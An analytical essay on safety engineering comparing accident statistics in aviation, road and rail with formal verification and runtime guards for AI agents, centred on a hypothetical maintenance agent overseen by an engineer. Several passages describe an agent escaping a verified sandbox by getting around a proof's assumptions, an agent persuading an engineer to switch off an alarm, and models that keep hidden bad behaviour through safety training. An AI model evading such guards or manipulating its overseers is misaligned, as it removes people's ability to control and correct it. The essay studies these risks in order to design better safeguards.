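The code that enforces a limit can itself be faulty. Crowdfund Insider's *Gnosis Pay Security Breach and Smart Contract Vulnerabilities Analyzed in New Report* (2026) describes how an attacker drained dozens of Gnosis Pay wallets in June 2026 through a flaw in the component meant to delay payments so that wallet owners could cancel them. No authorised user had to misbehave, and a proof that no payment skips the delay might have prevented the theft. Engineers have begun to verify such code. OtterSec's *Solana formal verification*, for example, describes a mostly working prototype for proving critical properties of a multi-signature program.

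Someone must also be able to change the limits, and that power must itself be restricted. The Bybit signers signed away control of the wallet, including the rule that required their signatures, rather than approving an oversized payment. A specification could require any change to the approvers, the limits or the guard to wait 72 hours, during which any one approver could cancel it. That would have given Bybit three days to notice, if somebody had checked the pending changes on a display that the attackers did not control. The drawback is that urgent repairs to the guard would have to wait too.

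### The approver's judgement

The company asks Maya to approve changes because nobody has written a specification for a good change. If the company can specify part of what makes a change good, such as "no change deletes the backups", the guard can enforce that part, which then no longer depends on Maya being honest or avoiding mistakes. The company can also vet staff, train them and audit their decisions, but this gives only evidence about their judgement and good faith, not proof. Maya still decides the questions that nobody could specify, such as whether a fix is worth its risks or whether the alarm on server 4 is faulty.

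## Operator error in transport accidents after automation matured

Pilots, drivers and train crews have supervised reliable machines for decades, and accident records show that operators' mistakes make up a large share of the accidents that remain. But accidents have become much rarer, partly because engineers built machines that catch or block those mistakes. The records therefore don't establish the common view that people become the main cause of accidents once machines are reliable. If that view is right, a company that proves its guard correct will still face most of its danger through people.

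### Accident rates across generations of aircraft

Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) sorts commercial jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. The table gives the ten-year average rate of fatal accidents per million flights for the last three. The figures for the third and fourth generations run to 2025, but those for the second are older because Airbus stops calculating an average when a generation makes too few flights.

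| Generation | First in service | New technology | All fatal accidents | Loss of control in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1964 | Better-integrated autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computer-controlled flight with built-in limits | 0.04 | 0.00 |

About half of the fourth generation's remaining rate comes from accidents that killed only people on the ground. Without them it is about 0.02.

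Airbus also compares the generations by type of accident, using averages over their whole time in service. Collisions with terrain, in which a crew flies a controllable aircraft into the ground or the sea, were 87% less common in the third generation than in the second. The newer aircraft have navigation computers and map displays that show the crew where they are. They also have a warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is about to hit it.

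Fatal loss-of-control accidents were 91% rarer in fourth-generation aircraft than in the third generation. In the fourth generation, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers do not carry out commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, for example by stalling it.

Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or the side of the runway, fell by 60% between the same two generations. Most overruns happen because the aircraft comes in too fast or too high. Newer systems calculate during the landing whether the aircraft can stop before the runway ends, and warn the crew if it can't. Only 18% of the world's fleet has Airbus's version, and excursions are still the most common type of accident in which an aircraft is lost.

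Engineers prevented most of these accidents without making pilots any less fallible, though a newspaper would probably attribute many of them to pilot error. Airbus's definition of loss of control excludes cases mainly due to equipment failure, and in a collision with terrain the crew still has control. A stall of this type requires both a mistaken command and an aircraft that obeys it, and the flight computers stopped the aircraft from obeying. The fraction of risk that a technical safeguard can reach, f, therefore includes many accidents that begin with a human mistake.

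### How a share can rise while the rate falls

Between the second and third generations, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by 82%. Their share of all fatal accidents rose from about 31% (0.34 of 1.11) to about 43% (0.06 of 0.14) because other fatal accidents fell even faster. The larger share therefore doesn't show that better instruments made pilots' handling of the aircraft a bigger problem.

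The pattern reversed with fourth-generation aircraft, which had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the decade to 2025. All other accident types together therefore rose from about 57% of fatal accidents to 100%, even though their rate halved from 0.08 to 0.04.

Both rises in share went with a fall in risk, so only accidents per flight can show whether people have become more dangerous.

### What the aviation figures leave out

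Airbus's own aircraft flew 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, and its generation categories favor it. The Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes followed from a faulty requirement, counts as third generation because it lacks the newer type of flight control. Airbus counts an accident as fatal even if it only seriously injured someone, and it classifies accidents by type, such as "loss of control", rather than by cause.

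Newer aircraft also fly in later decades, with better training, airports and air traffic control. Comparing 0.14 with 0.04 avoids part of this problem because both figures cover the same ten years, but different airlines fly the two generations on different routes. The declines by accident type are better evidence that technology mattered. More careful airlines would have fewer accidents of every type, but the largest decline between the third and fourth generations was in the type that the new flight computers are designed to prevent.

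Accidents are now so rare that a single one can noticeably change the rate. In June 2025 a Boeing 787, a fourth-generation aircraft, crashed after take-off and killed 260 people. Airbus has left the crash out of its figures until investigators classify it. Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, so they cannot have made many more than 210 million in ten years. One more accident would therefore add at least about 0.005 per million flights to the rate, a quarter of the 0.02 figure.

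Airbus also excludes sabotage, terrorism, military action and suicide. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The aircraft was an Airbus A320, the first fourth-generation type. Its computers would have prevented a stall, but a steady descent towards a mountain was within their limits. The terrain alarm could only warn the co-pilot, who already knew. The captain was kept out by a reinforced cockpit door of the kind airlines had fitted after the hijackings of September 2001.

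The crash is too old to count in the latest ten-year averages, and Airbus's rules exclude it from the earlier ones too. The low rates therefore cover only crews who were trying to land safely. They provide no evidence on whether deliberate harm by authorised users has become rarer, and the technology behind the low rates does little to prevent such harm.

### Why operators fail when the machine needs them

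Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can make an operator's job harder. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recounts that some people were then calling for operators to be removed entirely from complex plants after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station.

The psychologist Bainbridge described designers who think operators are unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers make mistakes too, which cause problems in the plant. They also leave operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

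Taking over from a computer requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while one who is out of practice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The operator also needs a sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to develop this sense. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time for this, and something has usually already gone wrong.

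Experiments showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Bainbridge points out that a company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to check the computer's decisions.

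Some remedies are simple. If stopping the process is safe and inexpensive, it should stop automatically. Operators can control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, although simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has anticipated. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training.

None of this implies that automation increases accidents. For accidents that begin with a failure of the automation:

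accidents per flight = P(the crew has to step in) × P(the crew fails, given that it has to step in)

Better automation reduces how often a crew has to step in, while Bainbridge's argument is about how often the crew fails when it does. In a made-up example, a crew that has to step in once in 1,000 flights and fails once in 1,000 attempts has one accident per million flights. With better automation, the crew might have to step in only once in 100,000 flights but, being out of practice, fail once in 100 attempts. Accidents then fall to one in ten million flights, even though the crew is ten times more likely to fail when it steps in. In both cases an investigator could attribute every accident to the crew.

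### What investigators found on the flight deck

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) examined how pilots were managing automation in practice. The working group included the US Federal Aviation Administration, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers. It reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 reports filed mainly by pilots about events on their own flights, and data trained observers collected on 9,155 ordinary flights. It also interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

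The group concluded that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation. In about a quarter of the accidents, pilots were overconfident in the automatic systems. In more than half, they were so far removed from the flying that they were not ready to take over. Some pilots lacked confidence in their own skills and were more comfortable leaving a difficult situation to the automation.

Pilots also confused the autopilot's modes, each of which controls for a different target. In vertical speed mode, for example, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb even if the aircraft loses speed. In 2004 a crew used this mode at high altitude, and their regional jet reached 41,000 feet with dangerously little speed before it crashed. Pilots had selected a wrong mode in 27% of the accidents. Some modes also change without a direct command. Crews who followed the standard procedure of calling out and checking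 each mode still got confused. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out beforehand what the autopilot would do.

Errors in entering data into the navigation computer had remained a problem since an earlier FAA report in 1996. Some stemmed from the computer's design. One airline described how crews could enter an instruction to reach a given height by a given point into one type of computer in the usual way and see an entry that looked correct, but get the wrong guidance. An accident report could easily list this as a pilot's programming error.

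The group selected accidents that involved control of the flight path, and it warned that its percentages don't describe accidents in general. The categories also overlap. More than 60% of the accidents involved an error in flying by hand, which fits Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, but few of the airlines that worried about this had measured it. The best hint comes from abandoned landings, which pilots seldom perform. Crews abandoned only 3% of unstable approaches, and they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, in 98% of those attempts, but nobody has comparable figures for crews who flew by hand more often.

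In November 2022, the FAA issued guidance on managing the flight path. SKYbrary's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2025) lists it as further reading.

### Accidents that operators prevent

The working group's first finding was that pilots routinely reduce risk and that the aviation system depends on their doing so. Crews met bad weather on almost 60% of the observed flights and an equipment malfunction on 20%. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first entered it into the computer.

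If the same 20% applied to the 35.2 million flights of 2025, crews handled a malfunction on about seven million of them. Airbus counted three fatal accidents that year. Most malfunctions are minor, and the number of crashes that pilots prevented is unknown because hardly anyone collects data on problems that a crew solved. In one famous rescue, the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had disabled both engines. The working group noted that the flight computers also helped by keeping the aircraft from stalling.

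Accident records often omit the failures that pilots corrected, and including them can reverse the apparent lesson. In a hypothetical million flights, the automation fails dangerously 100 times. Pilots save 99 of those flights and lose one, and they also crash one aircraft that had nothing wrong with it. Investigators find a pilot's mistake in both accidents, so human error accounts for 100% of accidents. Without pilots there would have been 100 accidents instead of two, a 50-fold increase that nuclear engineers would call a risk achievement worth of 50.

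*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists tend to treat variability in human behaviour as a problem to remove or control, but that training, procedures and automation would seldom work without people who adapt them to the situation.

### The 94% figure for road crashes

The best-known statistic about human error comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It reported that the "critical reason" for a crash lay with the driver in 94% of cases, with the vehicle in 2%, and with the road or weather in 2%, and was unknown in the rest. NHTSA's researchers had investigated 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and weighted them to represent about 2.2 million.

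The researchers normally assigned each crash one critical reason, which they defined as the immediate reason for the event that made the crash inevitable or nearly so. This is often the last failure in a chain. According to the fact sheet, the critical reason is not meant to be the cause of the crash or to assign fault. The researchers also judged the vehicles mainly by looking at them from the outside, so they would have found a bald tyre more easily than a fault in the engine or transmission.

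Choosing the last failure as the cause of a crash usually means choosing the driver, who is usually the last one able to avoid it. If a driver looks down at a phone for three seconds and hits a stopped car, and automatic braking would have prevented the crash, then the crash needed both the glance and the absence of automatic braking. The two events form a minimal cut set, so each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100% for crashes of this type. A researcher who has to choose a single critical reason chooses the glance. So even if drivers are the critical reason for 94% of crashes, vehicle technology could still prevent far more than 6%.

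People have used the figure to support opposite policies. A resident cited it in written testimony to the Maine legislature to argue that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer, although the survey had hardly inspected the vehicles. The US Department of Transportation often used it to promote automated vehicles, according to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), objected that the number relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility, and NHTSA agreed to change the wording on its website. She said in Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) that NTSB investigations look at the vehicle, the road and the regulator as well as the driver.

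The figure does not imply that automated cars would prevent 94% of crashes, because automation brings failures of its own. The NTSB (2026) investigated two crashes from 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, hit stationary cars and killed three people. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before either impact. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the system, and that its camera-based attention check could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Drivers could also switch off Ford's automatic emergency braking while using the hands-free mode. NHTSA's method would probably have assigned both crashes to the driver.

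An older American study, from 1979, attributed 92.6% of crashes at least partly to driver error, according to Visual Expert. The two studies used different methods, but their figures are almost the same, even though American road deaths per mile driven fell by more than half in the decades between them.

### Who dies on European railways

Railways are a different test because most of the people who die on them are not operating anything. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) reports 750 deaths in railway accidents in 2024, 40% fewer than in 2010.

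| People killed in 2024 | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised people on the tracks | 492 | 65.6% |
| Users of level crossings | 191 | 25.5% |
| Passengers | 16 | 2.1% |
| Staff and others | 51 | 6.8% |

Trains striking people and accidents at level crossings caused 98% of the deaths, so fences and bridges would have saved more people than better signals. Preventing every collision between trains, every derailment and every fire would have saved only about 15 lives, reducing the risk by a factor of 1.02.

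Railway signals still matter because deaths would rise sharply if they stopped working. Rare disasters are also missing from the figures for ordinary years. In most years since 2010, passengers made up 1–5% of the dead, but in 2013 their share reached 9%, and one derailment accounted for 79 of the 97 passengers killed. In 2023, a crash in Greece killed 49 passengers, about nine in ten passenger deaths that year. A safety case about catastrophe has to cover these rare years, and ordinary years give little information about them.

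As in aviation, railway accident statistics exclude deliberate acts. Eurostat reports suicides separately, and there were 2,357 on EU railways in 2024, more than three times the number of accident deaths. The percentage of railway deaths attributed to any cause therefore depends on whether suicides are included.

#### The Santiago de Compostela derailment

On 24 July 2013, a passenger train derailed at Angrois, on the edge of Santiago de Compostela in north-west Spain, after entering a bend with an 80 km/h limit at about 180 km/h. The driver had just been on the phone to a colleague on the train. The crash killed 80 people and injured more than 140, according to RTVE's *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia* (2026).

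The driver missed the braking point, and the line had no equipment there to slow a train automatically if the driver did not. The derailment would not have happened without both, as with the crash involving the phone. A proof about the signalling software would not have helped unless the specification had included the bend, and the people responsible for the line had left that hazard to the driver.

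The courts instead had to decide who deserved punishment. They first convicted the driver and an official of Adif, the company that runs the track. A later ruling cleared the official, leaving only the driver convicted. The courts had established that the line was deficient but could not attribute this to the only Adif official on trial, as Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026) explains. Several judges complained that responsibility in the rail sector was too fragmented to find who was to blame. In October 2026 a judge suspended the driver's two-and-a-half-year sentence until the government decides on a pardon, as González reported in *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia* (2026).

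A statistician who took the verdict as the cause would attribute this accident entirely to human error. But the investigators had made nine recommendations for the rail system, which the authorities did not finish carrying out until 2023, according to Praza Pública's *Outro accidente na alta velocidade* (2026).

### What carries over to AI

Bainbridge's argument closely fits the maintenance agent. The company uses the agent because it writes code faster than the staff, and perhaps better, and then asks Maya to check the code. Maya's attention may drift, and if she no longer writes code, she will also become worse at spotting problems in it. An estimate of her reliability from her first week will be too optimistic a year later. The company could test her by planting harmful changes, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

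A company can usually pause a software agent with little disruption, whereas an airline cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air. The company can therefore use Bainbridge's simplest remedy and have the agent stop automatically whenever a monitor detects something odd. This works only for harm that takes time to develop, since pausing does not undo a leak of customer records.

Flight computers that prevent stalls are a useful model for a guard on an AI system. They enforce a few limits whatever the pilot commands, and they reduced accidents sharply without anyone having to specify what good flying is. A guard that forbids an AI from deleting backups would work the same way. Aviation engineers knew which limits to choose because decades of crashes had shown that stalls and collisions with terrain killed the most people, but AI developers have no such record.

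AI developers also have too few trials, whereas fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that an AI agent has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in six months, a company would need about 3,000 separate six-month deployments without a catastrophe. The agent would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers now release new models every few months. Running 3,000 copies at once would provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, because copies of the same model share its flaws.

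The largest difference between transport and AI is the type of hazard. Unlike mountains and bends, attackers look for gaps in a safeguard, and so do agents that search for ways around obstacles. Airbus and Eurostat count suicides separately from accidents, so their accident tables leave out much intentional harm. A plane's automation can mislead a pilot through a faulty sensor, as on the 737 MAX, but it doesn't choose its words to win the pilot's agreement, the way the agent does when it asks an engineer to switch off the alarm on server 4.

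For ordinary mistakes, the company can still collect the data that accident records lack. For every thousand changes, it could log how many harmful ones the agent proposed, how many the guard blocked, how many Maya rejected and how many reached customers, though all four counts would miss harmful changes that nobody notices. The log would give separate rates for the agent, the guard and Maya, and show whether Maya catches a smaller share of mistakes as the agent improves.

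## The case that proofs narrow what must be argued informally

Flight computers made stalls far rarer without making pilots any less fallible, and supporters of formal proof expect something similar from proofs about AI systems. They accept that important claims will stay unproved. Their case is that proofs make those claims fewer, clearer and easier to check, for four reasons:

1. A proof replaces an open-ended list of possible failures with a short list of assumptions.
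2. A proof that covers every possible action stays valid when the AI becomes more capable, while test results may not.
3. Reviewers can spend their effort on the claims that remain.
4. Outsiders can check a proof without trusting the person or program that wrote it.

### A short list of assumptions

Quinn Dougherty, who works on Guaranteed Safe AI, agrees with most of Hatfield-Dodds's criticisms of it but still thinks the work is worthwhile. Dougherty describes a system as modules connected by "pipes". If engineers prove that each module and each pipe works as specified, any remaining error must come from the world-model gap or the specification gap.

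In the company's payment system, the modules might be a parser that reads the agent's orders, a guard that limits them and a program that sends them to the bank. Without proofs, a reviewer looking for ways a bad payment could get out has to consider bugs in all three modules, messages that one module misreads from another, and unusual combinations that no tester tried. With proofs, the reviewer can focus on whether $100 is the right limit and whether the computer and the bank behave as the model assumes. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found fit this pattern, since none was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

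However, a short list can still contain very broad items. "The world model matches the world" is one line but can fail in many ways. How much a short list helps depends on whether someone can check each item. Staff can check that the agent has no other route to the bank by listing its accounts and network connections, but they cannot determine by inspection how engineers will react to its messages. Proofs therefore narrow the argument a great deal for the sandbox branch and only slightly for the persuasion branch.

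Attackers can also target whatever the proof assumes. For example, they could tamper with steel beams during manufacture so that an engineer's model of how they bend is wrong. As with Rowhammer, Omohundro would add such weaknesses to the formal models, but that covers only known weaknesses.

Dougherty goes further and predicts that reducing the specification gap to an acceptable size will be conceptually easier than solving the problems that other approaches to AI safety face. Dougherty and Hatfield-Dodds disagree mainly about this prediction, and neither has much evidence yet from systems that deal with people.

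### Proofs that hold for any AI

Moon and Varshney's proof lets the AI request any action of a fixed form, so it does not depend on how capable or well-behaved the AI is. Moon and Varshney compare this with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when the power fails, and with relief valves, which open at a set pressure whatever caused it. They rank safety evidence by the situations it covers:

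situations someone tested ⊆ situations from a stated distribution ⊆ all possible situations

Only a proof reaches the highest level. Test results can mislead when the AI or its circumstances change. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which models with hidden bad behaviour kept it through standard safety training. They place ordinary sandboxes at the lowest level, because people have audited them but not proved them correct. The Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026 had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

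The theorem still holds for a more capable AI, but the risk can rise. Suppose the company's current agent has a 1% chance of escaping from a tested sandbox and a 0.1% chance of escaping from a verified one by getting around the proof's assumptions. For a much better agent, the chances might be 20% and 2%. The proof still cuts the risk tenfold, but the new agent in the verified sandbox is twice as likely to escape as the old agent in the tested one. The company does not need to redo the proof for each new model, but it must recheck the assumptions.

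#### Why the interface has to be narrow

A proof about the AI model itself would avoid the need for a guard, but nobody knows how to produce a useful one for a large model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. One common method, interval arithmetic, shows the difficulty in miniature. It tracks the lowest and highest values that each quantity could take. For the function

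f(x) = x − x, with x between 0 and 1

the answer is always 0. But the simplest version of the method forgets that both terms are the same x, so it computes a lowest value of 0 − 1 and a highest value of 1 − 0, and reports a range from −1 to 1. Over billions of operations, such overestimates can grow until the result says nothing. Better methods keep track of how quantities are related, at a much higher computing cost. Omohundro agrees that this approach probably won't work for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

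Omohundro would instead bar an AI from acting in a dangerous setting unless it supplies a program or control policy with a proof of safety. One critic replied that such a rule would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that people should use ordinary programs where they work as well as machine learning, but that machine learning will stay ahead on many jobs and someone has to deal with the risks there.

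How much work the maintenance agent can do depends on where the company puts the narrow interface. The agent can do most of its work if it has a full shell inside the sandbox and the verified interface covers only the point where changes leave. The proof then covers less, because it doesn't establish that the changes themselves are harmless. A company that wants both a capable agent and harmless changes has to rely on Maya or on tests to check the changes.

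Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers can keep AI confined to answering questions. Anyone can ask such a system which action would be best, have a program carry it out, and repeat. The system has then become an agent without its developer changing anything.

### Where reviewers spend their effort

Google's Android operating system offers some evidence that a guarantee lets reviewers concentrate on what it doesn't cover. Programs in older languages such as C and C++ can read or write memory they shouldn't, and attackers use these memory-safety flaws to take over devices. Rust, a newer language, prevents these flaws with checks during compilation and while the program runs. Rust's guarantee is narrower than a proof that a program meets a full specification, but like such a proof, it holds for every input as long as its assumptions hold.

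Some low-level code needs operations that the Rust compiler cannot check. Programmers have to mark these sections "unsafe", so a reviewer knows where the assumptions are. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. The code for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio, had two unsafe sections, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). Extra attention to them led engineers to a possible bug that depended on the timing of events, and they added protection against it.

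Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than comparable C++ changes and needed about 20% fewer revisions. Google's engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ ones.

#### Threat modelling

Hatfield-Dodds's argument that researchers should spend their time on threat modelling rather than proofs is weaker now that AI can write proofs with little human effort. But the people who can write a good specification are often the same people who would do the threat modelling, and their time is still scarce.

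Much of the work is the same with or without a proof. To write down what the payment guard must forbid, the staff have to list the ways the agent could lose money, and a good list would include a thousand payments of $100 each. The proof then establishes that the guard enforces the rules they chose. For a payment system this is worth having, and it takes little extra work once the list exists. For persuasion, making the list is nearly all of the work, because a proof can enforce so few of the rules the list would suggest.

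#### Overconfidence

The word "guarantee" may make managers less careful about everything the proof assumes. Hatfield-Dodds, who declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, does not think any of its proposals would guarantee safety, because safety depends on the whole system, including the people around it. Hatfield-Dodds supports Ammann's plan to add runtime monitors, but says a real guarantee would make them pointless.

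Dougherty partly agrees. Engineers sometimes compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that a danger gets through only if the holes line up. Dougherty thinks proofs supply some of the slices, and that "guaranteed safe" is therefore the wrong name. Ammann doesn't claim that the approach deals with all AI risks, and says so at the start of the reply to critics.

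A dispute from February 2026 shows how easily readers could misunderstand such a claim. Cryspen, which publishes a cryptography library with formally verified parts called libcrux, wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), which was already in a dispute with Cryspen and so is not a neutral judge, responded by listing what it considered three bugs. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. The third was in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. Whether a faulty specification counts as a bug in verified code depends partly on definition, but a customer who read "no bugs" would hardly expect the specification to be an exception.

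### Checking a proof without trusting its author

An outsider who reads a developer's test results has to trust that the developer chose fair tests and reported them all, or get access to the system and repeat the tests. But anyone with the files for a proof can run the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro relied on this when they proposed accepting software from an untrusted AI.

Checking a Lean proof safely takes care because, as *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains, a Lean file can change how Lean reads it. Authors can define their own notation and write the code that interprets it, and that code can run other commands, including ones that read or write files. So a theorem may not mean what it seems to mean, and an outsider who opens a hostile file may run the attacker's program.

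Outsiders can protect themselves by opening the file on an isolated machine, passing the finished proof to a separate checker, and reading the final statement without the author's notation. They then don't need to trust the developer's reasoning, but they still have to judge whether the statement is the right one. They also need to confirm that the developer runs the program the proof describes, which is hard if the program sits on the developer's own servers.

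### Omohundro's stronger claim

Omohundro responds to critics that, although formal verification does not make safety easy, a complex system without a proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness. Omohundro blames decades of insecure software on "sloppy" design and on opposition to formal methods, especially a 1979 article by three computer scientists.

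Commercial jets have low accident rates although nobody has proved a whole aircraft safe, which contradicts the claim if it covers every danger. The claim is more plausible for software that attackers search for weaknesses, and that search is getting faster. *Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports, from Google's figures, that software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 different vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

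Even if the claim is true, it works in only one direction:

no proof ⟹ probably unsafe

The claim that an AI without a safety proof is probably unsafe does not imply that an AI with one is safe. Nobody can yet prove that an AI that talks freely to people will not manipulate them, so anyone who accepts the claim should conclude that such an AI is probably unsafe. That is a reason to restrict what the AI does, but it doesn't support the idea that proofs would be enough.

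Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters of proofs point to closed, well-understood settings when asked whether proofs are feasible, but to general AI systems that will soon be dangerous when asked why proofs are needed. Hatfield-Dodds concedes that different people often give these two answers. The objection still applies to any safety case that uses proofs about closed settings to support a claim about a general-purpose agent.

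### The bet on an unpickable lock

In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called the Guaranteed Safe AI programme "vaporware", meaning a product announced but never delivered, and asked for a demonstration. A supporter replied that the founding paper was less than a year old and that funders such as ARIA, a British government research agency, were paying for projects to test it. Moon and Varshney have since verified a small agentic framework, but that is a demonstration in software, and an earlier bet by Hatfield-Dodds concerns the physical world.

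Supporters had proposed building a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Today's locks sense the shape of the key and check it with the same parts, and lockpickers exploit this by feeling how those parts respond. A better design might separate the two, so that nothing on the attacker's side reveals the correct shape. Hatfield-Dodds expected the project to fail and offered odds of up to ten to one. One of Dalrymple's co-authors accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

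- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has a formally verified design, if the proof does not cover mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching locks exist.
- If the locks do exist, the co-author wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no expert makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to a charity that both accept.

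The design has to allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the lockpickers may study it beforehand. A member of the team that runs the online forum LessWrong will settle disputes.

In early December 2026 the bet was still open, with the first deadline less than four weeks away. Leaving aside the charity outcome, Hatfield-Dodds comes out ahead on average if the lock's chance of success is below 1 in 11 (about 9%). The co-author therefore only had to believe the chance was higher than that, and didn't have to expect to win.

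If no lock appears by the deadline, that will probably show only that nobody finished one in time, which is weak evidence about proofs. If an expert picked a verified lock, that would be much more informative, because it would show that the world model or the definition of picking was wrong. Readers have already disagreed about that definition. One suggested settling in advance what counts, to exclude, for example, a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another thought any definition would have holes and preferred to leave the question to the arbiter.

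### Memory-safety flaws in Android

Android is the best-documented case of engineers removing most of a class of fault. From about 2019 its developers wrote more and more of their new code in memory-safe languages, mainly Java, Kotlin and Rust, and left most of the old code in place. Two Google posts give the number of memory-safety flaws found and their share of all flaws. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities* (2024) has the most recent counts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other two, so they are approximate.

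| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws | All flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 290 | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 240 | 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | 150 | 110 |

Memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all reported flaws for the first time in 2025, according to Vander Stoep. Their number rose slightly in 2023 even though their share fell, because people reported an unusually large number of flaws of all kinds.

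The number fell even while most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages, because flaws are concentrated in new code. Engineers find and fix them over time, and Google models the density of flaws that remain in code of age t as

density(t) = density(0) × e^(−t/λ)

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With a lifetime of 2.5 years, code that is five years old has e², or about 7.4, times fewer flaws per line than new code. So Google got most of the benefit by making new code safe, and ordinary testing and repair took care of much of the rest. This also means that the new languages do not deserve all the credit. Google had improved its testing tools as well, though it argues that other projects with the same tools saw no comparable change.

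#### The effect on total risk

By 2024 memory-safety flaws had fallen by a factor of about six, but flaws of all kinds by a factor of only about two. The other flaws rose, roughly doubling between 2019 and 2022. If they had stayed at 70, the total would have fallen by a factor of nearly three. More code, more searching or a shift of attention to other types of flaw could each explain the rise, and the published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

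A count treats all flaws as equally dangerous, which they are not. In 2022 memory-safety flaws were 36% of the total but 86% of those that Google rated critical. Over the preceding few years they were also 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were known to have used. The choice of measure changes the most that a perfect guarantee could achieve from that point on:

| Measure of risk in 2022 | Fraction a guarantee could reach (f) | Largest possible risk reduction factor |
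|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| Critical flaws | 0.86 | 7.1 |

Google concluded in 2024 that Android's overall security risk had fallen along with memory-safety flaws. The severity figures make that likely, since a memory flaw often gives an attacker access to everything a program can reach, while many other flaws expose only one type of information. But Google inferred the fall from the types of flaw it found and did not measure harm to users, who can also be tricked into handing over passwords without any flaw in Android.

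Raw counts have become even harder to interpret. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* that the November 2026 update alone fixed 216 flaws, more than the table implies for all of 2024. The two figures may not cover the same components, and AI tools now find flaws that people used to miss.

The guarantee has held up well. By late 2025 Android had about five million lines of Rust, and engineers had found one potential memory-safety flaw in it, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is too few to estimate the ratio reliably, but even if nine more remain undiscovered, the density in Rust would still be about 500 times lower.

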